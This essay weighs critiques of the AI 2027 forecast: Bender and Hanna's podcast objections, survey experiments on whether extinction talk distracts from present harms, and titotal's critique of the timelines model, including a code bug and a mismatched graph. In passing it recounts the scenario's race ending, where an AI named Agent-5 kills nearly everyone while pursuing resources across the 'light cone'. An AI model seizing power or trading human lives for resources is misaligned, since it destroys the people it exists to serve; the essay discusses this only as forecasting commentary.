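Bender and Hanna returned several times to what they called the scenario's "Sinophobia". They pointed to the authors' comparison of their work to a war game over Taiwan, the arms race with China and the theft of Agent-2. Hanna likened the chapter titled "China Wakes Up" to American anti-immigration propaganda from around 1900. AI 2027 adds in footnotes that some of the spies may be acting under coercion, which Bender took as a sign that the authors knew how the passages looked and had hidden an apology in the notes. Hanna thought the text was written for people like Elon Musk and the Trump adviser David Sacks, and that OpenAI had already settled on China as its most reliable argument.

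This criticism is weak as an accusation of prejudice against Chinese people. Spying on AI companies is reasonable to forecast, and the note that a spy may have had no choice makes the portrayal more sympathetic. In the race ending, Americans cast the fatal vote, so China is not the villain there either.

There is better evidence for a different complaint, that AI 2027 takes Washington's point of view. Most of that evidence is in the slowdown ending, which Bender and Hanna barely discussed. In this ending, the one where things go well, the Chinese Communist Party is overthrown and the United States controls the world. AI 2027 says its authors do not endorse everything in the ending, but a reader in Beijing could fairly question who would find it hopeful.

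### People without politics

Hanna studies protest, and one sentence about late 2026 annoyed her more than anything else in the scenario: "There is a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC." The number is small for Washington, where by her count the protests against the Iraq War drew 300,000 at their height. She also thought the authors misunderstood why people march. In her view, people usually protest about jobs, the economy and other things in their lives that a technology affects, and rarely about the technology itself. The only people she had seen organizing against AI itself were small groups worried about extinction, whose events drew about ten people.

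A listener in the live chat searched AI 2027 for the word "union" and reported zero results. Hanna said the people in the story were NPCs, video game background characters with no aims of their own. Bender added that the President has to be Donald Trump, because the story was published in April 2025, is set in 2027 and refers to the President as "he". But the character reads a memo of options, defers to his advisers and puts off major action, none of which sounded like Trump to her.

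The scholars' most useful objection is that AI 2027 leaves out political responses that could change how the story goes. Hanna granted that parts of the jobs passage were plausible, and said employers were already using AI to discipline workers. But in the scenario, the public responds with only a single march after AI throws the market for junior programmers into turmoil.

The real 2026 had more politics than the one in AI 2027. In April, newsroom workers at ProPublica walked out for 24 hours after management refused to rule out layoffs linked to AI, according to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. Senator Bernie Sanders held a press conference with leaders of unions representing nurses, teachers, flight attendants and auto workers. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher who attended, described it on a later Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 episode, *Bernie Goes Down the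 X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Activists and local officials were also fighting new data centers across the United States.

How this affects the forecast dates is less clear, because a one-day newsroom strike is far from enough to slow AI research. Assuming no slowdown is a legitimate way to build the timelines model, but it leaves out what Hanna thinks will decide the outcome, and someone who read only the story would not know about the omission.

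### Inevitability as hype

Bender and Hanna chose AI 2027 as an example of what they consider a standard tactic in AI marketing, presenting AGI as certain to arrive if companies get enough data, resources and money. Someone who believes this will argue about how to prepare for AGI and stop asking whether anyone should build it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues would reject the description. In a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong forum exchange, they say they are "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope their scenario does not happen. Their published medians also leave plenty of room for later dates.

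The story's structure still supports Bender and Hanna. Both endings reach superintelligence by April 2028. The committee's vote affects who controls it, and the website offers no third ending in which the world decides not to build it. The choice between the two endings is also weaker than it looks. Harms, reviewing the scenario for MIRI, shared the authors' fears but called the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and thought the slowdown relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

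Bender makes a confident prediction of her own. In May 2026 she played a clip in which the AI researcher David Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took 20 years. She replied that she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen". Kokotajlo and colleagues never claimed to be that confident that it would happen.

Bender refuses the question of when "AI" will overtake people partly because of the term itself. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist. If she is right, the question makes little sense. But the forecast doesn't need the term. Lifland and Jurkovic define the superhuman coder by the work it does, how fast and at what cost, and a system can meet that definition whatever it is called.

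### Why they would not debate

AI 2027 invited disagreement and offered to pay for it. Hanna took this as a demand to "debate me, bro", and asked what she was supposed to do if she thought every premise was absurd. "We're gonna ridicule them," Bender said. The reasoning is that debating whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2035 concedes that it is coming and treats the authors as scholarly opponents.

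She also said that the authors look fringe but quote OpenAI, and that reviewers at mainstream AI conferences expect researchers to compare their systems with OpenAI's models. She concluded that anyone who wants to claim to do serious AI research should be "shunning these people hard". The two hosts also defend mockery as a method in 404 Media's podcast episode *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, which discusses why ridicule works to keep big technology companies' claims in check.

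The method makes the critics less accurate. Because they did not intend to answer the forecast, they said that a figure had no source without opening the supplement on computing power, and they did not find out what FutureSearch was. The method also makes their criticism less useful to an undecided reader, who learns that two experts find the scenario ridiculous but not what they expect to happen by 2027 or what would change their minds.

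Mockery also led these critics to read AI 2027's footnotes aloud, and some of its most revealing lines are there. People who argue about doubling times rarely get to them. Mockery also makes it easier for others to object. In AI Humanist's *Emily Bender five ways to resist AI* (2026), a writer who heard Bender speak that year was grateful to her for "opening space for others to voice their own resistance". The writer also noted that Bender has the safety of tenure, while most people have to do what their boss says.

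### The TESCREAL argument

"They're TESCREALists," Bender said of AI 2027's authors near the start of the episode. "We should not be surprised." Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to that site's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* They made their full case in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, arguing that seven overlapping ideologies motivate so many companies to want to build AGI. The paper is not about AI 2027, but most of the seven ideologies are easy to find in the scenario or in its authors' backgrounds.

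| Ideology | Central idea | Trace in AI 2027 or its authors |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, even beyond the human species | Cures for aging and uploaded brains by late 2029 |
| Extropianism and cosmism | Posthuman minds should settle space and remake it | Robots spread through the solar system and ring the Sun with satellites |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon | AI takes over AI research and speeds it up |
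| Rationalism | A community founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to reason better | Ties to LessWrong; Alexander's blog has Bayes' rule as its tagline |
| Effective altruism | Reason and evidence should guide efforts to do good | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ties to the movement |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important concerns in ethics | Agent-5 plans for the "light cone" |

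*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, presents it as an account of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field. Gebru and Torres trace the ideologies to Anglo-American eugenics. In an interview with Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Torres called early transhumanism "eugenics on steroids" because it aimed to replace the human species with something better instead of just improving it. Torres also pointed out that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the idea of existential risk, once listed "dysgenic pressures" among such risks, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children.

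In the same interview, Torres said believers expect superintelligence either to bring people into a posthuman utopia of abundance or to be uncontrollable and destroy them. These outcomes are very close to the two endings of AI 2027, although its authors are uneasy about who holds power in the good one.

Two details discussed on the podcast show how this argument applies to the text. In the race ending, Agent-5 reasons that starting to colonize space a few years late would lose it only "a tiny sliver of the light cone" (the light cone is the part of the universe that anything leaving Earth could ever reach). Bender laughed that the writers had imagined a superintelligence and given it their own opinions. That isn't quite fair, because any system seeking resources might make the same calculation. The second detail supports the argument better. After the AI kills nearly everyone, robots scan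 the victims' brains and store copies, and a footnote adds, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died." Even as a grim joke, this makes sense only to someone who takes seriously the idea that a stored copy of a brain is the person.

The eugenics part of the argument applies much less well to AI 2027. Hanna based the connection on Alexander's blog linking to a writer she associates with race science, which is not evidence about a forecast of computing power. The paper's claim is also narrower than the way people use the label. In a guide to it, Globaia cautions that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

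### Does it matter where an idea comes from?

Brennan objects at length in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* that an idea's origin does not settle whether it is true. Someone who thinks AI might cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, while someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Brennan writes that they disagree about a fact and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Calling people TESCREALists doesn't establish how likely advanced AI is or how dangerous it would be. Brennan adds that Torres treats the seven ideologies as one creed, although many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

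Brennan does think the label is useful for identifying assumptions shared by people who otherwise disagree. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both believe that human minds are not special, that the future will get strange quickly and that AI will do much to shape it. Outsiders can see such shared assumptions more easily than the people who hold them. Brennan's conclusion is less careful, because it judges Torres's critique by its supposed origin in "a complete rejection of technological progress".

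The best answer to the objection starts from those shared assumptions. When a defender pointed to Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI, the critic in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* replied that leaving shows one serious disagreement, not that he rejected the company's other assumptions. Readers can check a measured trend without considering who drew it. But much of AI 2027 consists of judgments that nobody can check yet, such as how much a given AI speeds up research, so readers have to consider how reliable the judges are and how independent they are of one another. If most of the 100-odd people who commented on drafts learned to think about AI in the same circles, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 100 people who formed their opinions separately.

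So the TESCREAL argument is a reason to give the scenario's guesses less weight, but not to reject its conclusions. The same caution applies to everyone, including Bender and Hanna, who also work among people who mostly agree with them. The forecasters they laughed at were closer to the truth about coding than they were.

### The distraction charge

AI ethics scholars had also been arguing, since well before the scenarios appeared, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, and Hanna and Bender made the same argument in *Scientific American*. *Big bang, low bar* later criticized the *Nature* editorial.

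El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, explicitly applied the charge to AI 2027 in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a paper that also covers *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He relies heavily on Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. He quotes her as telling the Web Summit in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI was already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. He also attributes to her the claim, from another speech, that three or four companies are gathering unprecedented power in plain sight while the public discusses "science-fiction scenarios".

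El Louadi sorts the risks into two levels. Level 1 covers observable risks, such as lost jobs, amplified bias and concentrated power. Level 2 covers speculative ones, misaligned superintelligence and AI that keeps improving itself, and he lists the current impact of both as "None observed". He argues that mixing the levels directs money and policy toward rules for something that does not exist, lets the largest companies pose as the only competent guardians and escape antitrust and privacy law, and leads the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

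The distinction is sensible, but El Louadi does not keep to it. His figure for lost jobs, more than 300 million "at risk", is a projection, yet he puts it on the level reserved for what people can observe. His case against self-improvement also has problems. He shows that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold, but gains have to shrink as scores approach 100%. He also quotes a supposedly exhaustive review of self-improvement by "McKenzie et al." that is missing from his references.

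El Louadi also counts sixty years without an intelligence explosion as evidence against one. That is reasonable up to a point, but AI 2027 puts the explosion in 2027, so both sides expected none by November 2025. He concedes that his data cannot rule out a later acceleration, and events in 2026 weakened his empirical claims more than his political ones. His abstract also says AI 2027 asserts that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years, which ignores the authors' distributions. He does cite AI 2027 as his source when he describes how chatbots flatter their users, a Level 1 fault.

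### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries about AI. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the *New York Times*.

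As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction charge is right, they should also have lowered ratings of present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table gives the results for those ratings. The adjusted P value corrects for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call an effect real.

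| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
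| Impact if they happen (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven changes was in the direction the charge predicts. It fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with more people. Regardless of what they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

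Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Her caution is right, because participants in the experiments gave their opinions immediately after reading five headlines, which is far less than a scenario that takes an hour or more to read.

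Other evidence also suggests that the public is hard to distract in this way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They write that campaigns focused on extinction have not produced lasting mobilization.

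### Attention in Washington

Whittaker, Hanna and El Louadi are mostly worried about institutions, however, which the experiments did not study. Legislatures have limited hearings and staff, so they may have to choose between issues that a person can worry about at the same time. In the May 2026 episode, Hanna said that policy on existential risk was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". Her example was SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. She said it had foreclosed work on discrimination, labor protections, copyright and data transparency, but she did not name a bill that failed because of it.

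Another of the episode's examples suggests the opposite. To show that the Senate had already paid attention to existential risk, Bender recalled that Chuck Schumer had devoted one of his nine AI forums to it, but the other eight were on other subjects.

Sanders prompted the episode by holding a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Krueger and the physicist Max Tegmark. When Krueger said that AI companies were using AI to write almost all their code and were trying to automate their research, Bender responded that he was "just reciting the thing from AI 2027". Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centers and labor only in passing and then spent most of the event on doom. A few weeks earlier, though, he had appeared with the union leaders at an event Maréchal thought was "really on point". He had therefore covered both subjects within a month, even though the panel left little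 time for data centers and labor.

Maréchal said that people at progressive nonprofits in Washington want to ally with those who fear extinction because the same policies would address both groups' concerns. She told them this was impossible, "because the X-risk thing is made up". That doesn't follow, since a law that reduces discrimination does so even if some of its supporters voted for it out of fear of a superintelligence. The funding gave her a better argument. Effective altruists were paying for congressional primary campaigns, fellowships and think tanks, and the partner who funds an alliance usually has the most say over which laws it asks for.

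## The June 2025 critique of the timeline model

Bender and Hanna went back to the story when they reached the timelines supplement, but a computational physicist who blogs as titotal read the supplement and the roughly 300 lines of code behind it. He had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but changed his mind as it kept spreading and a YouTube video about it drew millions of views. In June 2025 he published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Lifland checked a draft for factual errors.

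titotal left the plot and the takeoff alone. He examined only the forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive.

### From fifteen minutes to infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast that date in two ways. The simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches a length at which, in the forecaster's judgment, an AI could do all the coding at an AI company. These are its main inputs:

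| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start (March 2025) | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Horizon needed for a superhuman coder | 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 1.5 work-months (240 hours) |
| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that growth is superexponential | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that growth is slower than exponential | 10% | 10% |

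Most of these are the middles of wide ranges. The doubling time, for example, could be anywhere from 2.5 to 9 months. The program draws a random value from each range, calculates a date, and repeats this thousands of times to get a distribution of dates.

Lifland set his threshold so high because he thought METR's tasks were tidier than real work. He expected an AI that could do six-month projects at a real company to be good enough, and guessed that this corresponded to about ten years on METR's scale. Jurkovic set a much lower threshold, noting that METR's own human testers had a horizon of only about 90 minutes.

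Infinitely many curves grow faster than an exponential. The supplement picks one with a single rule, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal turned the rule into an equation. Let T0 be the time for the first doubling and α the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks, so here T0 is 4.5 months and α is 0.1. The doublings take T0, then T0(1 − α), then T0(1 − α)², and so on. This is a geometric series, and the first n doublings take

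t = T0 × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for the number of doublings gives n = ln(1 − αt/T0) / ln(1 − α). The horizon after n doublings is the starting horizon H0 times 2ⁿ, so

H(t) = H0 × (1 − αt/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon rises faster and faster as the bracket falls steadily from 1 toward 0.

| Months after the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
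|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 42 | 161 hours | 14 million hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The two curves are almost the same for a year. After three years they differ by a factor of about 155. After 45 months, around the end of 2028, the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. For any later date the equation returns complex numbers, which can't represent a time horizon.

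titotal accepted that a curve can be a good approximation for a while even if it breaks down later, and the program stops using it once the horizon reaches the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz went further. A model of a singularity that produces nonsense after the singularity is failing acceptably, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, and he found it rather fitting.

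More seriously, the superexponential curve reaches infinity at T0/α, a date that does not depend on the starting horizon. Suppose the best AI of March 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. It would need about 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's threshold. Those doublings would take more than 13 years on the exponential curve but only eight months on the superexponential one. When a Reddit user ran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

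Lifland replied that the chance of superexponential growth was meant for AIs at their present level, and that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lower that chance too. Mowshowitz agreed that the model breaks at such low starting horizons, but said this did not matter for a forecast that starts from 15 minutes. That is a fair answer about nanoseconds, but the same property affects a choice the forecasters did face. Lifland's threshold is more than 80 times Jurkovic's. Reaching it takes 29 months longer on the exponential curve, but less than eight months longer on the superexponential curve. In nearly half of the simulations, then, one of the largest disagreements between the two forecasters has little effect on the date.

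The date depends heavily on α instead. If each doubling time is 5% shorter than the last, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and if it is 15% shorter, after 30. titotal called it "crazy" that the original model fixed α at 10% without a range or an explanation. Lifland had already given α a range in an update dated 7 May 2025, which the team put on the website without announcing it. titotal was right that α needed a range, but adding one mostly widened the forecast and moved the median by only one month, according to the table of changes.

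### Why growth would speed up

Whether to believe in the bend at all depends on the arguments for it, and titotal found four in the supplement.

The first argument was that AI companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. GPT-4 reportedly came out seven months after its initial training, and Grok 3 after one month. Lifland and Jurkovic thought this made superexponential growth more likely. But titotal pointed out that it made such growth less likely, because shrinking delays bunch public releases together and make progress look faster than it was inside the companies. Lifland agreed and withdrew the argument.

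The second was that the time horizons METR measured had been doubling faster since 2024. titotal replied that this could also be a switch to a faster but steady exponential or, as METR had suggested, a one-time gain from training models to act as agents. Mowshowitz thought a temporary gain was probably not close to over, since so much about agents was still easy to improve. He agreed that nobody knew which of the three explanations was right.

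The third argument was that long tasks differ less than short ones do. A person who can run a one-month project can probably run a two-month project, while going from one day to two may take new skills. Under the 10% rule, the step from one month to two takes about 37% less time than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because there are many more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. He thought that an amateur could do a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but that a year's job needs someone with years of experience.

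The fourth argument was that an AI better than people at everything could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this only in a footnote and doubted that it applied to METR's measure, which counts whether an AI succeeds and does not compare it with people. By late 2025 it had become the first of their two main arguments. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland repeats it and argues that no exponential reaches infinity with a finite amount of computing and algorithmic progress. His other main argument, a fuller version of the third, is that tasks that take months mostly require planning, noticing mistakes and revising the plan, and an AI that has learned to do this can keep applying it. He now thought the team should have given superexponential growth more than a 45%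 chance.

The argument from infinity is valid, but it shows only that the curve must bend somewhere before such an AI exists, if one ever does. The bend could start at a horizon of a day or of a century, and the forecast for 2027 depends on which. Lifland's May update partly accounts for this by starting growth as superexponential only 25% of the time and making the bend more likely as horizons get longer. titotal found this delayed bend bizarre. Lifland answered that the case for the bend is stronger at long horizons, because going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten.

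titotal's best objection came in the discussion that followed. On the original curve, the horizon goes from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and the equation bears him out. He asked what would happen in those five weeks to make an AI reliable at tasks ten times as long. Companies could not add much computing power or data in that time, and AI that speeds up AI research is no explanation, because the model adds that effect separately. He suspected that the authors were counting one effect twice. Mowshowitz concluded that they were not, since an AI might find longer tasks easier whether or not it was also helping with research. That settles the accounting but doesn't say what changes in the five weeks.

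Later evidence supports superexponential growth for one kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* says AIs are "well into" superexponential progress at 50% reliability on software tasks that are easy to check, because an AI can keep finding and fixing its own mistakes. It adds that poor judgment still holds AIs back on many other tasks. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons in recent data double every three or four months, and leaves open whether growth will become superexponential. The AI Futures Project has also made its dates depend less on whether growth is superexponential. One forecasting method in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses how much AI speeds up coding, which makes the shape of the curve matter far less.

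### Running the model backward

The curves in the table don't include the speedup from AI's help with research. They count time in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the program then shortens those months to account for the speedup. It does this for every curve, so even the "exponential" one bends upward. titotal thought the supplement should have said so clearly, and Lifland agreed.

To test the correction, titotal applied it to past years. Jurkovic had estimated that chatbots and coding assistants were making algorithmic progress 3–30% faster than it would be without them. By titotal's calculation, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. (The rounded speeds he gives, 1.1 and 0.6, would make it 83%.) He concluded that the equation was bad. When he combined the speedup with the superexponential curve, the result did not match METR's past measurements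 at all.

In their first reply in June, Lifland and Kokotajlo said they had not had time to look into this part, and that the speedup seemed "pretty reasonable intuitively". Mowshowitz thought titotal was technically right but was unsure how much it mattered. He did not expect curves that model a future effect to fit the past unless someone had designed them to.

It turned out to be a bug. The program starts with AI making algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast and ends, in Lifland's version, with a superhuman coder making it 8.5 times as fast. If x is the share of the way covered so far, the code calculated the speed in between as

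1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

Before the start, x is negative, and the further back it goes, the closer this gets to zero. The code in effect assumed that researchers without AI would make no algorithmic progress. The authors had meant to apply the growth only to AI's contribution, the part of the speed above 1:

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

This version goes back to 1, the speed of people working alone. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it gives a speed of 1.87, while the faulty version gave 3.06. Half of overall progress comes from computing power, which AI does not speed up in the model, so the overall pace at that point should have been about 1.4 times the 2024 pace. The faulty version put it at about 2 times.

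The AI Futures Project estimated that the bug had made the median date about nine months too early. Fixing it was the largest correction prompted by titotal's critique, and it came from the part the team had at first set aside. After the fix, the team found that the superexponential curve fits the past much better and the exponential curve fits it worse. The team attributes the better fit to luck, because none of them had run the model backward before publishing it.

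### Two curves, one set of data

titotal also asked how much METR's measurements could tell anyone about the shape of the curve. There were only eleven of them. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers. One was AI 2027's superexponential without the research speedup, for which the best fit has a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%. The other, which he called "quadexp", speeds up more gently and never becomes infinite. Both follow the data closely, and he found a negligible difference in fit. By 2030, however, the first gives an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

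He then drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, and read off when they would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues as an exponential | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
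| "Quadexp" | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | Never | Never |

He endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been "very at home on our own blog". Lifland thought that if growth is superexponential, quadexp is less plausible than his own curve, but he called this an intuition and agreed that his choice of curve was fairly arbitrary.

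On this point, titotal and Lifland largely agree about the facts but disagree about how to model them. When data are few, titotal preferred to keep the model simple, as METR had done by fitting a plain exponential. Lifland preferred to include every factor he thought important, even if he had to guess its size. His approach can capture a real change in the trend before the data show it, but its accuracy then depends on the guesses.

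### The benchmark fit the code never used

The authors' second model, which they trusted more, first estimates when an AI will score 1.5 on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks such as making training code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the best human would score roughly 1.5. The model then extends the time horizon from that date until AIs can do coding projects of about a month, and adds months for each remaining gap between such projects and the work of a real AI company.

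For the first step, the supplement shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which reaches 1.5 sometime in 2026. An S-curve's weak point is its ceiling, which early data cannot reveal. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a ceiling of about 2 and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year. titotal replied that every ceiling they tried was above 1.5, and that with a ceiling of 1.4 an AI would never reach 1.5. When he estimated the ceiling from the data, the curve had already almost reached it.

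Lifland answered this well by pointing out that the ceiling that best fit the data was about 0.5, while METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so everyone knew higher scores were possible. Mowshowitz thought the exact ceiling changed nothing important and that critics should know when they are nitpicking.

He could not as easily dismiss titotal's next finding, that the program never used the fitted curve. Instead, it used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in. The curve's 80% range was early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland's was September 2025 to January 2031.

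titotal first called this the clearest falsehood in the supplement because, he said, the write-up left those typed-in dates out. They were in fact in a table in the section on RE-Bench. He corrected the post, apologized and withdrew the word "falsehood", but still thought the write-up gave the impression that the curve fed into the model. That is a fair description of the problem. The supplement does print both sets of dates, and it warns that the range around the curve covers only uncertainty about the ceiling. But a reader who sees a fitted curve under the heading of a method called "benchmarks and gaps" will assume that the benchmark does some work in it.

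Lifland explained that the curve had "informed" the forecasters' judgment, and defended using intuition to adjust a calculation. He promised to make this clear, and he and Kokotajlo conceded that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. It was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time horizons. Mowshowitz defended the technique but thought Jurkovic's dates were unreasonably early.

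### FutureSearch's slower forecast

The second model consists mostly of judgments, so its results depend on who makes them. The supplement included a dissenting forecast from the beginning. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same model with their own estimates and got a median of 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After allowing for factors outside the model, such as politics and the economy, they moved their median to 2033.

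The table gives each forecaster's median estimate for every step after RE-Bench, in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The totals are only a rough guide, because medians do not add up exactly and AI assistance shortens the calendar time.

| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time horizon | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
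| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming 30 times faster and cheaper | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Most of titotal's critique concerned time horizons, about which FutureSearch was the most optimistic of the three. FutureSearch's date was later because of what METR's tasks leave out. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting settings and looking at the result, which they can't do on tasks without a score. FutureSearch also expected AIs to need a good memory for the changing and partly unspoken wishes of dozens of colleagues. It thought AIs would need far more than four months to learn to handle ten times as much code, particularly if companies first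 have to create artificial training data for it.

These are better reasons for a late date than a dispute over the curve, because they would hold even if horizons grew as fast as Lifland expected. However, in the supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic, the explanation for the 14.7 months FutureSearch allows for "other" gaps repeats every point from the explanation for the 18.3 months it allows for working without ready-made tests. This may be a pasting error. If it isn't, FutureSearch counted the same difficulties twice, in two steps that make up 33 of its 75 months.

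Lifland later said that he had mainly asked FutureSearch to estimate the inputs and had not specifically asked what it thought of the model's design. Its forecast is therefore an independent opinion on the inputs but not on the method. He also argued that printing three forecasts side by side showed readers how much depends on the inputs, which was true only for readers who opened the supplement.

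### The graph that did not come from the model

Most people saw a graph instead. AI 2027 included it in a box headed "Why we forecast a superhuman coder in early 2027", with a line curving up through METR's measurements and beyond. Alexander posted a version on Astral Codex Ten as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted one on Twitter and said that a newly released model was consistent with it, though he cautioned that it was far too early to tell.

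titotal found that the line did not come from the timeline model. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, while the model used 10%. The original graph also put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fit the curve badly. A later version showed horizons at 50% reliability, which the model does not forecast at all.

Lifland explained that he had drawn a simplified curve and chosen the 15% so that it would reach the superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. He had planned to use a real run of the model but ran out of time before the launch. After titotal's questions, he compared the published curve with the simulations that do reach a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it was barely within their range. He and Kokotajlo apologized and promised to fix it.

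The graph error was the most damaging of titotal's findings for a project that presents itself as checkable. Readers could compare new models with the line and think they were testing the forecast, when they were testing a sketch that Lifland had drawn to match the story. One reader on LessWrong called the graph deceptive, but the evidence doesn't show an intent to deceive. The error also didn't make the forecast look better in the way one might expect, since Lifland said new models would have landed above a correct line instead of on it.

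### The "least bad" model

The AI Futures Project paid titotal and Peter Johnson $500 each under its offer to reward people who found errors. Johnson's suggestions had led to the May update, whose largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns in research. In the time-horizon model, the update moved Lifland's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to February 2029. Fixing the bug moved it to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

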